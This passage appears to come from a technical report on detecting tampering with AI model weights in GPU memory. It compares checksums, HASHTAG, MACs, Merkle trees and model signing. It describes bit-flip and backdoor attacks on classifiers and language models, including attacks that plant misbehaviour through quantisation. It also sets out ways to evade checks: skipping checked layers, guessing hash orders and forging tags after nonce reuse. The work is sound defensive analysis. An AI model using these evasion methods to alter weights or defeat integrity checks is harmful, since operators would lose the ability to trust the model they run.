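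The perfect score is also partly true by definition, because Javaheripi and Koushanfar chose the number of layers after seeing how many would give detection in every run. An operator has to choose it beforehand. And 50 runs without a miss are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence.

The overhead is low, but higher than the smallest published figures suggest. The comparison with earlier schemes reports an overhead of at most 0.03% of inference time on the board's ARM processor, where ResNet-18 took 20.9 seconds and ResNet-34 took 40.8 seconds. On the board's GPU, the same classifiers took about 0.2 seconds. As a share of GPU inference time, the overhead is 11 to 178 times as large, though still below 1%. The slow baseline also explains most of the claim that HASHTAG runs 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR. For ResNet-20, HASHTAG's overhead is roughly 0.2 milliseconds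 and RADAR's is 3.5, a factor of about 18. These times come from different processors, and HASHTAG checked only eight of the 20 layers while RADAR checked all of them.

The other scheme in the comparison, which Javaheripi and Koushanfar call WED, is a weight encoding from *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020). It also covers only sensitive weights. *BitFlipScope* (2025) describes a detector of this type. The defender uses a secret key to turn the chosen weights into a binary code, keeps a copy, and infers an attack if the code for the current weights differs from the copy in many bits.

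| Classifier | Scheme | Detection | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | WED | 96% | 12% | 47 KB |
| ResNet-20 | HASHTAG | 100% | 0% | 0.5 KB |
| ResNet-34 | WED | 100% | 4% | 302 KB |
| ResNet-34 | HASHTAG | 100% | 0% | 0.8 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | WED | 100% | 6% | 26 KB |
| MobileNetV2 | HASHTAG | 100% | 0% | 1.3 KB |

The storage advantage is real, but the false-alarm column probably compares two different things. Liu and colleagues wanted their detector to ignore harmless random flips and react only to attacks. HASHTAG reacts to any change in a checked layer, harmless or not, and counts it as a correct detection. Its false-alarm rate is 0% by design, because the hash changes only when the weights do. For an operator who can easily reload a layer, an alarm about a harmless flip is a minor nuisance, so HASHTAG's simpler rule looks better.

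### An attacker who avoids the checked layers

Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume an attacker who knows the weights, the hash algorithm and which layers the defender checks. The attack in their experiments doesn't use the knowledge of which layers are checked. At each step it finds the most promising bit in every layer, tries flipping each one, and keeps the flip that raises the loss most. An attacker could avoid detection simply by leaving the checked layers out of that search. The hashes of those layers would then stay the same, however long they were, so the 1/256 bound does not apply to this attacker.

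Javaheripi and Koushanfar did not test how much damage such an attacker could still do, so the question remains open. In their ResNet-20 experiments, every flip fell in the eight checked layers and none in the other 12. Flips in those 12 layers presumably do less damage, so an attacker confined to them would need more flips, as attackers who avoid the sign bit do. But this doesn't show that the 12 layers are safe, because the attack skipped them in favor of more damaging flips elsewhere. For AlexNet, the defender checked one layer and left seven unchecked.

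Attackers with other goals may also prefer other layers. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports that one well-known method of planting a backdoor alters weights in the final layer, while others search all layers. The HASHTAG paper says that its method detects changes whatever the attacker's objective. That is true of the checked layers, but HASHTAG ranks layers by how much a change of sign would affect overall error, and the highest-ranked layers may not be the best ones for a backdoor.

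Hashing only selected layers looks least effective for large language models. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack that reduces a language model to nearly random guessing by flipping a single bit, while keeping the altered weight within the normal range for its layer. The attack ranks weights by a score that combines the gradient with the size of change this range allows. Because the flip affects only one layer, a check that skips that layer misses the attack. Hashing every layer closes this gap, and a defender without the compute to do so at every check could hash the layers in rotation.

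### How secret is the secret ordering?

HASHTAG hashes a layer's weights in an order that the defender chooses and keeps secret. Javaheripi and Koushanfar argue that even an attacker who has the tables cannot reproduce the hashes without this order. They don't say how many orders are possible. In their example, the weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array (kernel height, kernel width, input channels and output channels), and the program goes through them starting along the output channels.

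If the only secret is the order of the four dimensions, there are 4! = 24 possibilities. Allowing each dimension to be read backwards raises this to 384. A two-dimensional matrix, as in most layers of a language model, has only two orders, or eight with reversals. An attacker who guesses among 24 orders is right about 4% of the time, ten times the 0.4% that the hash is meant to allow. An attacker who can also read a layer's stored hash can compute the hash for all 24 orders and compare the results with it. About nine times in ten, only the right order will match. Giving each layer a different order helps little, since the attacker needs to know the order only for the layers they alter.

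The table would be a much better secret, because there are 256! (about 2^1684) ways to arrange it, far too many to try. HASHTAG already draws a random table for each layer, so an attacker who has seen neither the tables nor any hashes cannot calculate a matching change and has roughly a 1 in 255 chance with any pair they pick. Javaheripi and Koushanfar keep the hashes in memory on the processor chip, and the tables are small enough to go there too. If the tables are in GPU memory instead, an attacker with the access gained in *GPUBreach* could read them.

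If the tables were secret and every layer were checked, the scheme would offer decent protection against an attacker who can only flip bits. A one-byte hash would still give the attacker a 1 in 256 chance of escaping detection by luck. Javaheripi and Koushanfar suggest repeating the process and joining the results into a longer hash. This makes a lucky match less likely, but unlike a MAC, the longer hash has no proven limit on what a clever attacker can forge.

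### Why the chain is slow on large models

Each step of the Pearson hash needs the result of the previous step, so a processor has to handle the bytes one at a time. GPUs are fast because they run thousands of operations at once, which they can't do with a single chain of dependent steps. A program could split the layer into stretches, compute each stretch's result in advance for all 256 possible incoming values, and then join the stretches, but that takes 256 times as many look-ups.

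A table of hash speeds, *Alternative timings with Intel i7-6820H 3.5GHz (Lenovo P50 laptop from 2024)*, lists a 64-bit version of the Pearson hash at about 421 MiB per second. At that speed, one chain over a 70-gigabyte model would take about 160 seconds. A reworked version in the same table is about five times as fast and would need about 31 seconds. The non-cryptographic hash xxh3, which handles many bytes at a time, reached 44,601 MiB per second, enough for 70 gigabytes in 1.5 seconds if the memory could deliver the weights that fast. (The test inputs were only 256 kilobytes, so they fitted into the processor's cache.)

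HASHTAG took only 0.1 to 1.8 milliseconds because it read so little data. In the 1.3 milliseconds it spent on AlexNet, the laptop could have hashed about 0.6 megabytes, or 1% of that model's 61 million weights, and the ARM processor probably hashed less. The same method would take about two seconds for one layer of a 70-gigabyte language model with 80 equal layers, which is far too slow to repeat for every request.

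Starting a new chain every few kilobytes solves most of this. A 70-gigabyte model has about 17 million 4-kilobyte blocks, which a GPU could hash in parallel, and the hashes would total 17 megabytes. Shorter blocks also make the check harder to evade, as with a CRC. At the A6000's density of flips, one hash per 64-megabyte layer would leave about 400,000 undetected pairs per gigabyte, while one per 4-kilobyte block would leave about 25. But the hashes would no longer fit comfortably in on-chip memory, so the defender would need another way to protect them.

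### Later work

*AccHashtag* (Javaheripi, Chang and Koushanfar, 2022) still checks only the layers selected as vulnerable, but moves the hashing to an FPGA, a chip that its user can configure as a custom circuit. The hashing then runs alongside inference without competing for the processor. This hides the delay on small classifiers, but an attacker can evade detection as easily as before by changing only unchecked layers.

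Research on language models has largely taken other approaches. *SilentStriker* (2025) says that scanning billions of parameters for tampering requires a prohibitive amount of computation, and describes a shift towards monitoring the model's output. It then presents an attack designed to evade output monitoring, in which the altered model still writes fluently but gives wrong answers that resemble ordinary mistakes. The objection about computation applies to a hash that processes the weights one byte at a time, but much less to hashes that a GPU can compute in parallel.

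*LM-Fix* (2025) checks a layer's output rather than its weights. The defender runs a fixed test input through the model for one output token and compares a chosen layer's output with stored values. This detected more than 94% of single-bit flips and nearly all multi-bit flips, and slowed the models by about 1 to 7.7%. The older method, a Pearson hash of the weights, would detect every single-bit flip in the layers it reads, but it does not cover errors in the cache or the arithmetic, which *LM-Fix* can also detect.

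*BitFlipScope* locates faults in language models after an alarm. It can trace a fault to a layer and a bit by comparing the model with an intact copy, but only to a block of layers without one. It claims to be the first practical tool for this purpose. For stored weights, however, an operator with a separate hash for every layer can already identify which layer to reload without further analysis.

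Hashes of layers also miss changes to the model's code, like the altered cuBLAS instruction in *GPUBreach*, but few such changes do any harm. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a common arithmetic library, one at a time while running ResNet-50. Only 85 of the reversals lowered the model's accuracy, and another 148 caused crashes or time-outs. A random flip there would probably do nothing, but an attacker who knows which 85 jumps affect accuracy needs to reverse only one of them.

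## What do cryptographic hashes and secret keys add?

An attacker who knows which of the checksums or short hashes described so far is in use can calculate a change that leaves the check value the same. Cryptographic hash functions are designed to make this infeasible, even for an attacker who can choose all of the hashed data. A secret key protects against a different attack, in which the attacker overwrites the reference value.

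### Three kinds of resistance

NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists three properties that an approved hash function should have.

| Property | What must be infeasible |
|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Finding an input that produces a given hash |
| Second-preimage resistance | Finding a different input with the same hash as a given input |
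| Collision resistance | Finding any two different inputs with the same hash |

A weight check normally needs second-preimage resistance. The defender has fixed the correct weights *W* and stored their hash *H*(*W*) out of the attacker's reach, so the attacker must find different weights with the same hash. Preimage resistance matters less, because the attacker usually already has the correct weights, which match the hash.

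Some altered weights have the same hash as the originals. Some sets of 28 flips, chosen from the roughly 7,200 usable ones in the 16-bit layer from the CRC example, almost certainly leave the layer's SHA-256 hash unchanged. But the only known way to find such a set is to try one after another, which would take about 2^256 attempts.

Collision resistance matters if the attacker may have supplied the weights. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes a model and prepares two versions with the same hash, one harmless and one with a backdoor. The operator tests the harmless version and stores its hash. Anyone who can write to the GPU's memory can later swap in the backdoored version, and the check will still pass.

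Preparing such a pair is much easier than matching a fixed hash, because any harmless variant may match any backdoored one. Flipping or keeping the lowest fraction bit in each of 32 weights gives 2^32 nearly identical variants of each version. These form 2^64 pairs, enough for a 63% chance that at least one pair has the same 64-bit hash. The table gives the approximate work for hashes whose only weakness is their length, and for SHA-256.

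| Hash | Attempts to match fixed weights | Attempts to prepare a matching pair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, as in HASHTAG | 2^8 | 2^4 |
| 64 bits | 2^64 | 2^32 |
| 128 bits | 2^128 | 2^64 |
| SHA-256, 1 GiB layer | 2^232 | 2^128 |

The 232 bits come from NIST's formula for SHA-256, 256 − log₂(number of 512-bit blocks), and a 1 GiB layer has 2^24 blocks. The strength falls with the number of blocks because SHA-256 processes them in a chain, and an attacker can try to match any of the intermediate results. The 24-bit loss makes no practical difference. A 128-bit hash is long enough for weights the operator trained, but 256 bits is the sensible choice for weights from somebody else.

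*Recommendation for Applications Using Approved Hash Algorithms* (Dang, 2012) describes another defence against prepared pairs, for people who sign documents written by others. The signer mixes a fresh random value into the document before hashing it. An operator could likewise choose a random value after receiving the weights, prepend it to them and hash the result. Appending it wouldn't work, because two inputs that already collide in a chained hash still collide when the same ending is added to both. A MAC has the same effect as the random value if the supplier doesn't know the key.

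### When does the defender need a key?

An attacker can replace a stored hash with a new one but cannot compute a new tag without the key, so the tags can stay in ordinary GPU memory next to the weights. The defender has to protect only the key, usually 16 or 32 bytes, and the program that uses it.

A key adds much less if the reference values are already out of the attacker's reach. An 80-layer model with one SHA-256 hash per layer needs 2.6 kilobytes of reference values, which are easy to store safely. A key is more useful when the defender wants a check value for every 4-kilobyte block, because the reference values for a 70-gigabyte model then take up hundreds of megabytes.

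A MAC is poorly suited to publishing weights, because anyone who can verify a tag can also create one. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a draft NIST standard, note that a MAC's assurance, unlike a digital signature's, does not transfer to third parties. A MAC suits an operator who both creates and verifies the tags.

### HMAC, KMAC and keyed BLAKE3

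The obvious way to add a key is to put it in front of the weights and hash both, as *H*(*K* || *W*), where || means joining end to end. With SHA-256 this is unsafe. Its output is the complete internal state after the last block, so an attacker who sees one tag can continue the calculation and obtain a valid tag for longer data. HMAC prevents this by hashing twice:

*T* = *H*((*K*₀ ⊕ opad) || *H*((*K*₀ ⊕ ipad) || *W*)).

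*K*₀ is the key, padded with zeros to the hash function's block size (64 bytes for SHA-256), and ⊕ is XOR. The constants ipad and opad repeat the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C to the same length. The inner hash covers the weights and the outer one covers only the inner result, so the attacker never sees the state needed to extend the hash to appended data. A weight check should reject data of the wrong length anyway, but the protection adds only three calls to SHA-256's compression function, and a 1 GiB layer already needs 16.8 million.

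*SHA-3 Derived Functions* (Kelsey, Chang and Perlner, 2016) defines KMAC, which hashes the padded key, the weights and the requested tag length together. One hash is enough because SHA-3 outputs only part of its internal state. KMAC also accepts a customization string, a label that makes tags for different purposes unrelated even if the key and data are the same.

HMAC with SHA-256 and KMAC process a layer as a single chain, which runs poorly on GPUs. *BLAKE3* (O'Connor, Aumasson and colleagues, 2020) uses a tree instead. It splits the input into 1,024-byte chunks, hashes each one separately, and combines the results in pairs until only one is left. In keyed mode, a 32-byte key replaces the fixed constants at the start of every chunk and every pair. Each chunk's number is also an input to its hash, so swapping two different chunks within a layer changes the tag.

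For a 1 GiB layer, the tree has 2^20 chunks and 20 levels of pairs. Hashing a chunk takes 16 calls to the inner function and combining a pair takes one, so the combining adds only about 6% more calls. The tree lets a GPU hash thousands of chunks at once. O’Connor and colleagues aim for 128-bit security in all modes, the same level that Sönmez Turan and Brandão give for HMAC with SHA-256 against forgery.

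*The BLAKE3 Hashing Framework* (Aumasson, Neves and colleagues, 2024) says that BLAKE3's keyed mode can replace HMAC. That is reasonable on security grounds, but NIST's *Message Authentication Codes MAC* lists only three approved general-purpose algorithms, HMAC, KMAC and CMAC (a chained MAC built from a block cipher). Operators who must follow US federal standards could use ParallelHash, also from Kelsey and colleagues, which hashes blocks separately with a SHA-3 function and then hashes the results. ParallelHash has no key, so the operator would apply KMAC to its output.

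### Hashing with a secret polynomial

In *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality* (1981), Wegman and Carter introduced a way to authenticate data without running all of it through a cryptographic function. The defender secretly picks one function at random from a large family. The functions can be simple arithmetic, as long as any two different inputs collide under only a small fraction of them, a property called universal hashing. The defender then hides the function's short output with a secret random number, used only once, to make an authentication tag. Brassard points out in *On Computationally Secure Authentication Tags Requiring Short Secret Shared Keys* that unlimited computing power does not help an attacker forge these tags, but that the key grows with the number of messages. Modern versions use a cipher to generate the random numbers from a short key,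 so their security depends on the cipher.

The most common family uses polynomials. Let the weights form *q* chunks, each treated as a number *c*, and let *p* be a prime and *r* a secret number below *p*. The hash is

*H*ᵣ(*W*) = *c*₁*r*^*q* + *c*₂*r*^(*q* − 1) + … + *c*_*q* *r* mod *p*.

The toy layer's bytes are 5, 253, 12 and 7. With *p* = 257 and *r* = 3, the weighted sum is 5 × 81 + 253 × 27 + 12 × 9 + 7 × 3 = 7,365, so the hash is 7,365 modulo 257, or 169. The two sign-bit flips that parity, the sum and the XOR checksum did not detect turn the first two bytes into 133 and 125, which changes the hash to 142.

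The two polynomials differ by 128*r*⁴ − 128*r*³ = 128*r*³(*r* − 1), which is 0 modulo 257 only if *r* is 0 or 1. The check therefore misses the two flips for 2 of the 257 possible keys, including *r* = 1, which turns the polynomial into a plain sum.

The same argument covers any change. If an attacker changes the chunks by *d*₁ to *d*_*q*, the hash stays the same exactly when

*d*₁*r*^*q* + *d*₂*r*^(*q* − 1) + … + *d*_*q* *r* = 0 mod *p*.

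A nonzero polynomial of degree *q* has at most *q* roots modulo a prime. The change therefore goes undetected for at most *q* of the *p* possible keys, and an attacker who doesn't know *r* succeeds with probability at most *q*/*p*. This bound holds for every change, including one designed with full knowledge of the weights and the scheme. But the polynomial hash is linear, like a CRC, so anyone who learns *r* can make changes cancel just as easily.

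### The forgery bound for a 1 GiB layer

Bernstein (2005), in *The Poly1305-AES message-authentication code*, uses the prime 2^130 − 5 and chunks of 16 bytes, each with an extra 1 appended. The secret *r* has 128 bits, but Bernstein fixed 22 of them at zero to speed up the arithmetic, which leaves 2^106 possible values. The tag is

*T* = (*H*ᵣ(*W*) + AES_*k*(*n*)) mod 2^128,

where AES is the standard block cipher, *k* is a second secret key, and *n* is a nonce, a number that the defender uses for only one message.

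Shortening the hash from 130 to 128 bits makes forgery slightly easier. Up to eight different values of *H*ᵣ(*W*) − *H*ᵣ(*W*′) now lead to the same difference between tags, and each gives an equation with at most *q* roots. A single attempt therefore succeeds with probability at most 8*q*/2^106. A 1 GiB layer has 2^30/2^4 = 2^26 chunks, so the bound is

8 × 2^26 / 2^106 = 2^−77,

or about 1 in 1.5 × 10^23. For several attempts, the bound is multiplied by their number. Bernstein's proof also assumes that the attacker cannot distinguish the output of AES from random numbers. His web page, *Poly1305-AES*, gives a rounder bound that works out to 2^−76 for this layer, consistent with the allowance in the paper for an attacker who has seen up to 2^64 tags.

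| Data covered by one tag | 16-byte chunks | Bound per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 KiB block | 2^8 | 2^−95 |
| 128 MiB layer | 2^23 | 2^−80 |
| 1 GiB layer | 2^26 | 2^−77 |
| 128 GiB model | 2^33 | 2^−70 |

GMAC evaluates a similar polynomial in a number system with 2^128 elements, where addition is XOR. Any of these elements can be *r*, so the bound for the 1 GiB layer is about 2^26/2^128 = 2^−102. NIST describes GMAC as the encryption mode GCM with no data to encrypt, so hardware built for GCM can compute it. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a study of ways to record what an AI cluster sends over its network, did this by supplying the traffic as data to authenticate and leaving the text to encrypt empty.

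UMAC, published in 1999, uses a different universal hash. It adds secret numbers to successive words of the data, multiplies the results in pairs and adds up the products. With 32-bit words, two different inputs of the same length collide for at most one key in 2^32, so UMAC repeats the calculation with other secret numbers to make longer tags. Bernstein objects mainly that UMAC needs a large key, which slows down a server with thousands of keys. An operator checking one model's weights needs only one key, so its size matters little.

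### Reused nonces and exposed tags

If the defender uses the same nonce for two different sets of weights, subtracting their tags cancels the AES term and leaves an equation in which only *r* is unknown. Suppose the two sets differ only in the last 16 bytes, by an amount *d*. The equation is then *d* × *r* = *u* mod *p*, where *u* has at most eight possible values. Dividing each value by *d* modulo *p* gives a candidate for *r*, and nearly always only the correct candidate has zeros in all 22 bit positions where *r* must be zero. The attacker can then forge a tag for any weights under that nonce.

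Weight checks can easily run into this problem. The defender has to recompute each tag with the same nonce as the reference tag, or the two would not match. If somebody has altered the weights, the recomputed tag is a second tag under the same nonce. The checking program must therefore keep this second tag out of logs, error messages and any memory that an attacker can read, and report only whether the tags match.

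Exposed tags also weaken HMAC, KMAC and keyed BLAKE3, though less severely. An attacker who sees the tag for altered weights can write it over the reference tag so that those weights pass the check, but that tag doesn't help with any other change.

The defender can do without nonces if the reference values and the recomputed ones never leave protected memory. *H*ᵣ(*W*) can then serve as the check value, and the *q*/*p* argument still holds. Otherwise, the defender can encrypt the hash instead of adding a random number to it. For comparable schemes, Bernstein bounds the probability of forgery at roughly *C*(*C* + *D*)*L*/2^106, for *C* tags, *D* forgery attempts and messages of *L* bytes. He preferred nonces because this bound grows quickly with *C*. A busy network may need billions of tags, but a model with 128 layers of 1 GiB needs only 128, which makes the bound for one attempt about 2^−62.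 For weights, encrypting the hash looks like the better choice, because this risk is negligible and mistakes with nonces are easy to make.

### How long should a tag be?

An attacker who guesses a *t*-bit tag succeeds with probability 2^−*t*, or about *N*/2^*t* over *N* guesses. Sönmez Turan and Brandão require HMAC tags to have at least 32 bits, with a careful risk analysis for anything below 64 and a limit on failed verifications when the tag is shortened. In their example, an operator with 64-bit tags who accepts a forgery probability of 2^−40 must stop using the key after 2^24 (about 16.8 million) failed verifications.

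Every failed weight check raises an alarm, and an operator who investigates each one will never see millions of failures. Automatic recovery is riskier because an attacker can keep trying if the serving software quietly reloads a layer after each mismatch. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, assuming one attempt per second under automatic recovery.

| Tag length | One attempt | A year of attempts |
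|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.4% | Practically certain |
| 32 bits | 1 in 4.3 billion | 0.7% |
| 64 bits | 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 in 585 billion |
| 128 bits | 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 | 1 in 10^31 |

An unkeyed hash must be longer than a MAC tag because an attacker can test candidates against the hash without setting off an alarm. A thousand GPUs, each computing 10 billion hashes per second, would try 2^64 candidates in about three weeks. With a MAC, the attacker has to submit every guess to the defender's check. Most weight checks can therefore use a 64-bit HMAC tag but would need an unkeyed hash longer than 64 bits.

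Shortening the tag weakens polynomial MACs more than HMAC. Each bit removed doubles the number of tag differences that the shortened tag can't distinguish, and each of these can have up to *q* roots. For a 1 GiB layer with 64-bit tags, the bound on the probability of forgery is 2^26/2^64 = 2^−38 for GMAC, compared with 2^−64 for HMAC, so GMAC tags are better kept at the full 128 bits.

Amodo Design also rules out 64-bit hashes, because two different packets could have the same hash by accident. Its formula predicts such a match after about 5.4 billion packets, which a full 400-gigabit link could carry in nine seconds. This concern doesn't apply to a weight check, where two different blocks with the same hash do no harm by themselves, because the defender compares each block only with its own reference value.

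### Genuine weights in the wrong place

A tag that covers only a layer's contents stays valid wherever those contents are stored. Large language models usually repeat many layers of identical shape, so an attacker who can write to memory could copy layer 10 and its tag over layer 40. All the weights would be genuine and the tag would be correct, but the model would compute something else. The attacker could also restore weights and tags from an older version, perhaps from before the operator fixed a weakness. An attacker who has corrupted the GPU's page tables, as in *GPUBreach*, might not need to copy anything, because redirecting table entries could make the GPU read one layer in place of another.

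The defender can prevent this by including the context in the tag:

*T* = MAC(*K*, model || version || layer || block number || number format || weights).

The defender has to encode these fields unambiguously. If the program joins the digits, layer 1 block 12 and layer 11 block 2 both become 112. Kelsey and colleagues solve this in TupleHash by putting the length of each string before its contents, so that "abc" followed by "d" gives a different hash from "ab" followed by "cd". The same encoding works for a MAC's input. With KMAC, the defender can also put the fields in the customization string. With Poly1305, the defender can put the version, layer and block numbers in the 16-byte nonce, which ties the tag to its place and keeps the nonces unique.

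The version number stops an attacker from restoring old weights only if the checking program can compare it with the version that should be running. If the reference values are in a protected list with one entry for each position, the list already determines both position and version.

### One check value or many?

With one hash for the whole model, the defender learns nothing until the program has read every weight, and a mismatch doesn't show where the change is. Hashing smaller units separately lets the defender check them in any order and reload only those that have changed, but it requires more reference values.

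A Merkle tree lets the defender check weights in small blocks while protecting only one value, the root. For four blocks, the defender computes the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, then *h*₁₂ = *H*(*h*₁ || *h*₂) and *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ || *h*₄), and then the root, *H*(*h*₁₂ || *h*₃₄). To check block 3, the program hashes it, joins the result with the stored *h*₄ and hashes again, then does the same with the stored *h*₁₂ and compares the result with the protected root. An attacker can overwrite *h*₄ and *h*₁₂, but would have to find a second preimage for at least one of the hashing steps to make altered weights produce the same root.

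The table compares the options for a 70-gigabyte model with 80 equal layers, using SHA-256 for the hashes and 16-byte tags for the MAC.

| Arrangement | Stored values | What needs protection | Data read to check one 4 KiB block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hash for the model | 32 bytes | The hash | 70 GB |
| One hash per layer | 2.6 KB | All hashes | 875 MB |
| One hash per block | 547 MB | All hashes | The block and its hash |
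| Merkle tree over blocks | 1.1 GB | The 32-byte root | The block and about 25 hashes |
| One MAC tag per block | 273 MB | The secret key | The block and its tag |

BLAKE3 uses a Merkle tree internally, and its library documentation (Docs.rs, *blake3 1.8.7*) lists incremental updates among the tree's benefits. If an operator deliberately edits one chunk of a 1 GiB layer and has stored the tree, computing the new root takes 36 calls to the inner function (16 for the chunk and 20 for the levels above it), compared with about 17.8 million to rehash the whole layer. BLAKE3 also marks chunks, pairs and the root with different flags, so an attacker cannot pass off two joined hashes as a piece of the weights.

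Separate MAC tags take a quarter of the space of a full Merkle tree and need less work to check a single block. However, an attacker who reads the key can forge any tag. A Merkle tree contains no secret, so an attacker who can read and write all of the GPU's memory still cannot forge it if another machine stores the root and does the comparison. The root also covers the whole model, so an attacker cannot combine blocks from two versions, even if the defender never included a version number.

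## Where do the reference values come from, and what else has to be trusted?

Even the strongest hash cannot detect changes made to the weights before the defender computed the reference value. The publisher's digital signature is the best evidence that a downloaded model's weights are correct. But the signature covers files, and the bytes in GPU memory usually differ from the bytes on file, so the operator has to compute new reference values and keep a reliable link from them back to the signed model.

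### What a signature on the model file proves

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation published in 2025. The signing program hashes every file of the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature separately from the model. To verify the model, the user's program checks the signature, hashes the files it has received and compares each hash with the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry coalition CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature.

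A valid signature is of little use unless the user knows who made it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign without a long-lived private key. The training system obtains a short-term certificate that names the developer or automated job that is signing. A public log records the signature and certificate, so a publisher can notice signatures it never authorised. The user then has to specify which signer they expect. For example, IBM's instructions for its Granite models give an IBM email address.

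According to CoSAI, signature verification guarantees that nobody tampered with the files between signing and verification. CoSAI sensibly recommends verifying the files just before loading them from disk into memory, but the signature check cannot detect later changes in GPU memory.

The files can also change after they are checked and before they are loaded. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, studied KServe, a widely used platform for running models on clusters of servers. In its usual setup, a small program downloads the weights to a shared disk volume without verifying them, then exits before the serving software starts. Kliukovkin has proposed adding a check to this program. Hashing a 140-gigabyte model while it downloaded added less than 0.1% to the download time, whereas hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

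After this check, another program with access to the volume could still change the files. If only the serving software restarts, it reloads the files without a new check. An attacker who controls the storage could also supply an older model with a valid signature, so the operator has to check the version too. Kliukovkin leaves repeated checks of the files to future work, and even those would not examine the copy in GPU memory.

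### Why the bytes in memory differ from the file

Suppose the toy layer is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (5, −3) and (12, 7), which the file stores row by row as 5, −3, 12, 7. A kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, may work faster if the matrix is stored column by column, as 5, 12, −3, 7. The sum is still 21, but the polynomial hash from the earlier example changes from 169 to 200. If two GPUs share the work, each may hold only one column, so neither has all the bytes that the original hash covered.

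Operators also change the values themselves. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small correction stored as two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*. The serving software can merge the adapter into the weights in advance by replacing a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, which changes nearly every weight in the adapted layers. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, so a model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format to about 35 gigabytes, plus scale factors, in a 4-bit one.

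| Change before use | Effect on the weights | Is the publisher's hash still usable? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting across GPUs | Same values in several places | Yes, if the checker joins the parts in file order |
| Reordering for a fast kernel | Same values in another order | Yes, if the checker restores the file order |
| Merging an adapter | New values in the adapted layers | No |
| Quantisation | New values in another format | No |

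Restoring the file order takes extra work at every check, and an OMS hash normally covers a whole file, including its header, rather than one matrix. It is simpler to compute new hashes once, over the weights as the GPU stores them. Frameworks such as PyTorch scatter a model's layers across GPU memory (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025, *Sentry*), so the defender should hash each matrix separately instead of one long stretch of memory.

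Quantisation is the hardest change to verify. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a file format popular for running quantised models on personal computers. None contained enough information about the software that made the file for an outsider to recompute it and know that a mismatch meant tampering. But when Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details themselves in a trial on four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on an x86 machine.

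Small rounding differences cause much of the difficulty in reproducing quantised weights exactly. The quantisation program searches for the best scale factor for each block of weights. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation and round once, while others round after each step, so the search occasionally produces a different scale factor. With the same weights and settings, an ARM machine and an x86 machine produced different bytes in three of the four formats tested. Turning off the combined operation with a compiler setting made all four match, with no measurable loss of quality.

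Only an exact comparison with the expected file reliably detects small changes that can alter the model's output. Accepting a close match would be easier but unsafe. Liu and Tsai altered the numbers that represent a single word in the model, keeping each change too small for their statistical tests to detect. The model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot".

An operator who quantises the model in-house has an easier task than an outsider because they control the software and can rerun it. Liu and Tsai repeated the quantisation ten times in 16 test configurations, using the same program on the same machine, and got identical bytes every time. They did not test methods that quantise on a GPU, which may be less repeatable.

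### Deriving new reference values

An operator could derive the reference values as follows:

1. Verify the signatures on the model and any adapter, and confirm that both are the intended versions.
2. Merge, quantise, split and reorder the weights on a machine that runs no customers' programs and has ECC on.
3. Repeat the conversion on another machine and compare the results byte for byte. A memory fault or an intruder on only one of them would cause a mismatch.
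4. Hash each resulting matrix, or each block of it.
5. List the hashes with the name, shape, number format and GPU of each matrix. Add the hashes of the publisher's manifest, the adapter, the conversion program and its settings.
6. Sign the list with a private key that never leaves the conversion machines.
7. On the serving machine, load the weights and compare the bytes in GPU memory with the list before accepting any requests.

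Liu and Tsai recommend a similar signed list for anyone who publishes quantised models. It should also include a hash of the calibration data, the measurements that some quantisation programs use to decide which weights need the most precision. When Liu and Tsai recomputed these measurements from the same text, they got slightly different numbers, which changed 141 of the 335 weight arrays in the quantised model.

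The serving software must use the same layout every time. If it tests several kernels at start-up and chooses the fastest, the order of the weights may vary between runs, and an intact model would then fail the check. The operator needs to keep the choice of kernel constant and make a separate list of reference values for each type of GPU and each way of splitting the model.

A quicker method is to compute the reference values from GPU memory immediately after loading. This detects later changes equally well, but any change between the signature check and this computation becomes part of the reference. The risk is small for random faults and Rowhammer, because loading takes minutes and the model may run for weeks. If the attacker might control the host, the operator should use the longer procedure.

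Neither method shows that the model is harmless. Liu and Tsai cite attacks in which the publisher prepares full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantisation. An honest conversion of such a model reproduces the attack, and all the hashes match.

### Where to keep the key, the reference values and the checking code

A running check needs reference values, code to compare them with the weights and, for a MAC, a secret key. The table shows what happens when they are all in the same place.

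| Location | Random fault | Flip-only attacker | Memory-writing attacker | Host-controlling attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, with the weights | Detected | Usually detected, but flips could disable the check | Can read the key, forge tags or replace the code | Can skip the comparison |
| Host's main memory | Detected | Detected, unless the host's memory can be flipped too | Detected if the host hashes the weights itself | Can skip the comparison |
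| Trusted execution environment on the host | Detected | Detected | Detected if the environment hashes the weights itself | Cannot read the key, but can supply a clean copy of the weights |
| On-chip memory with its own checking circuit | Detected | Detected | Detected | Can bypass the chip or load an older signed model |

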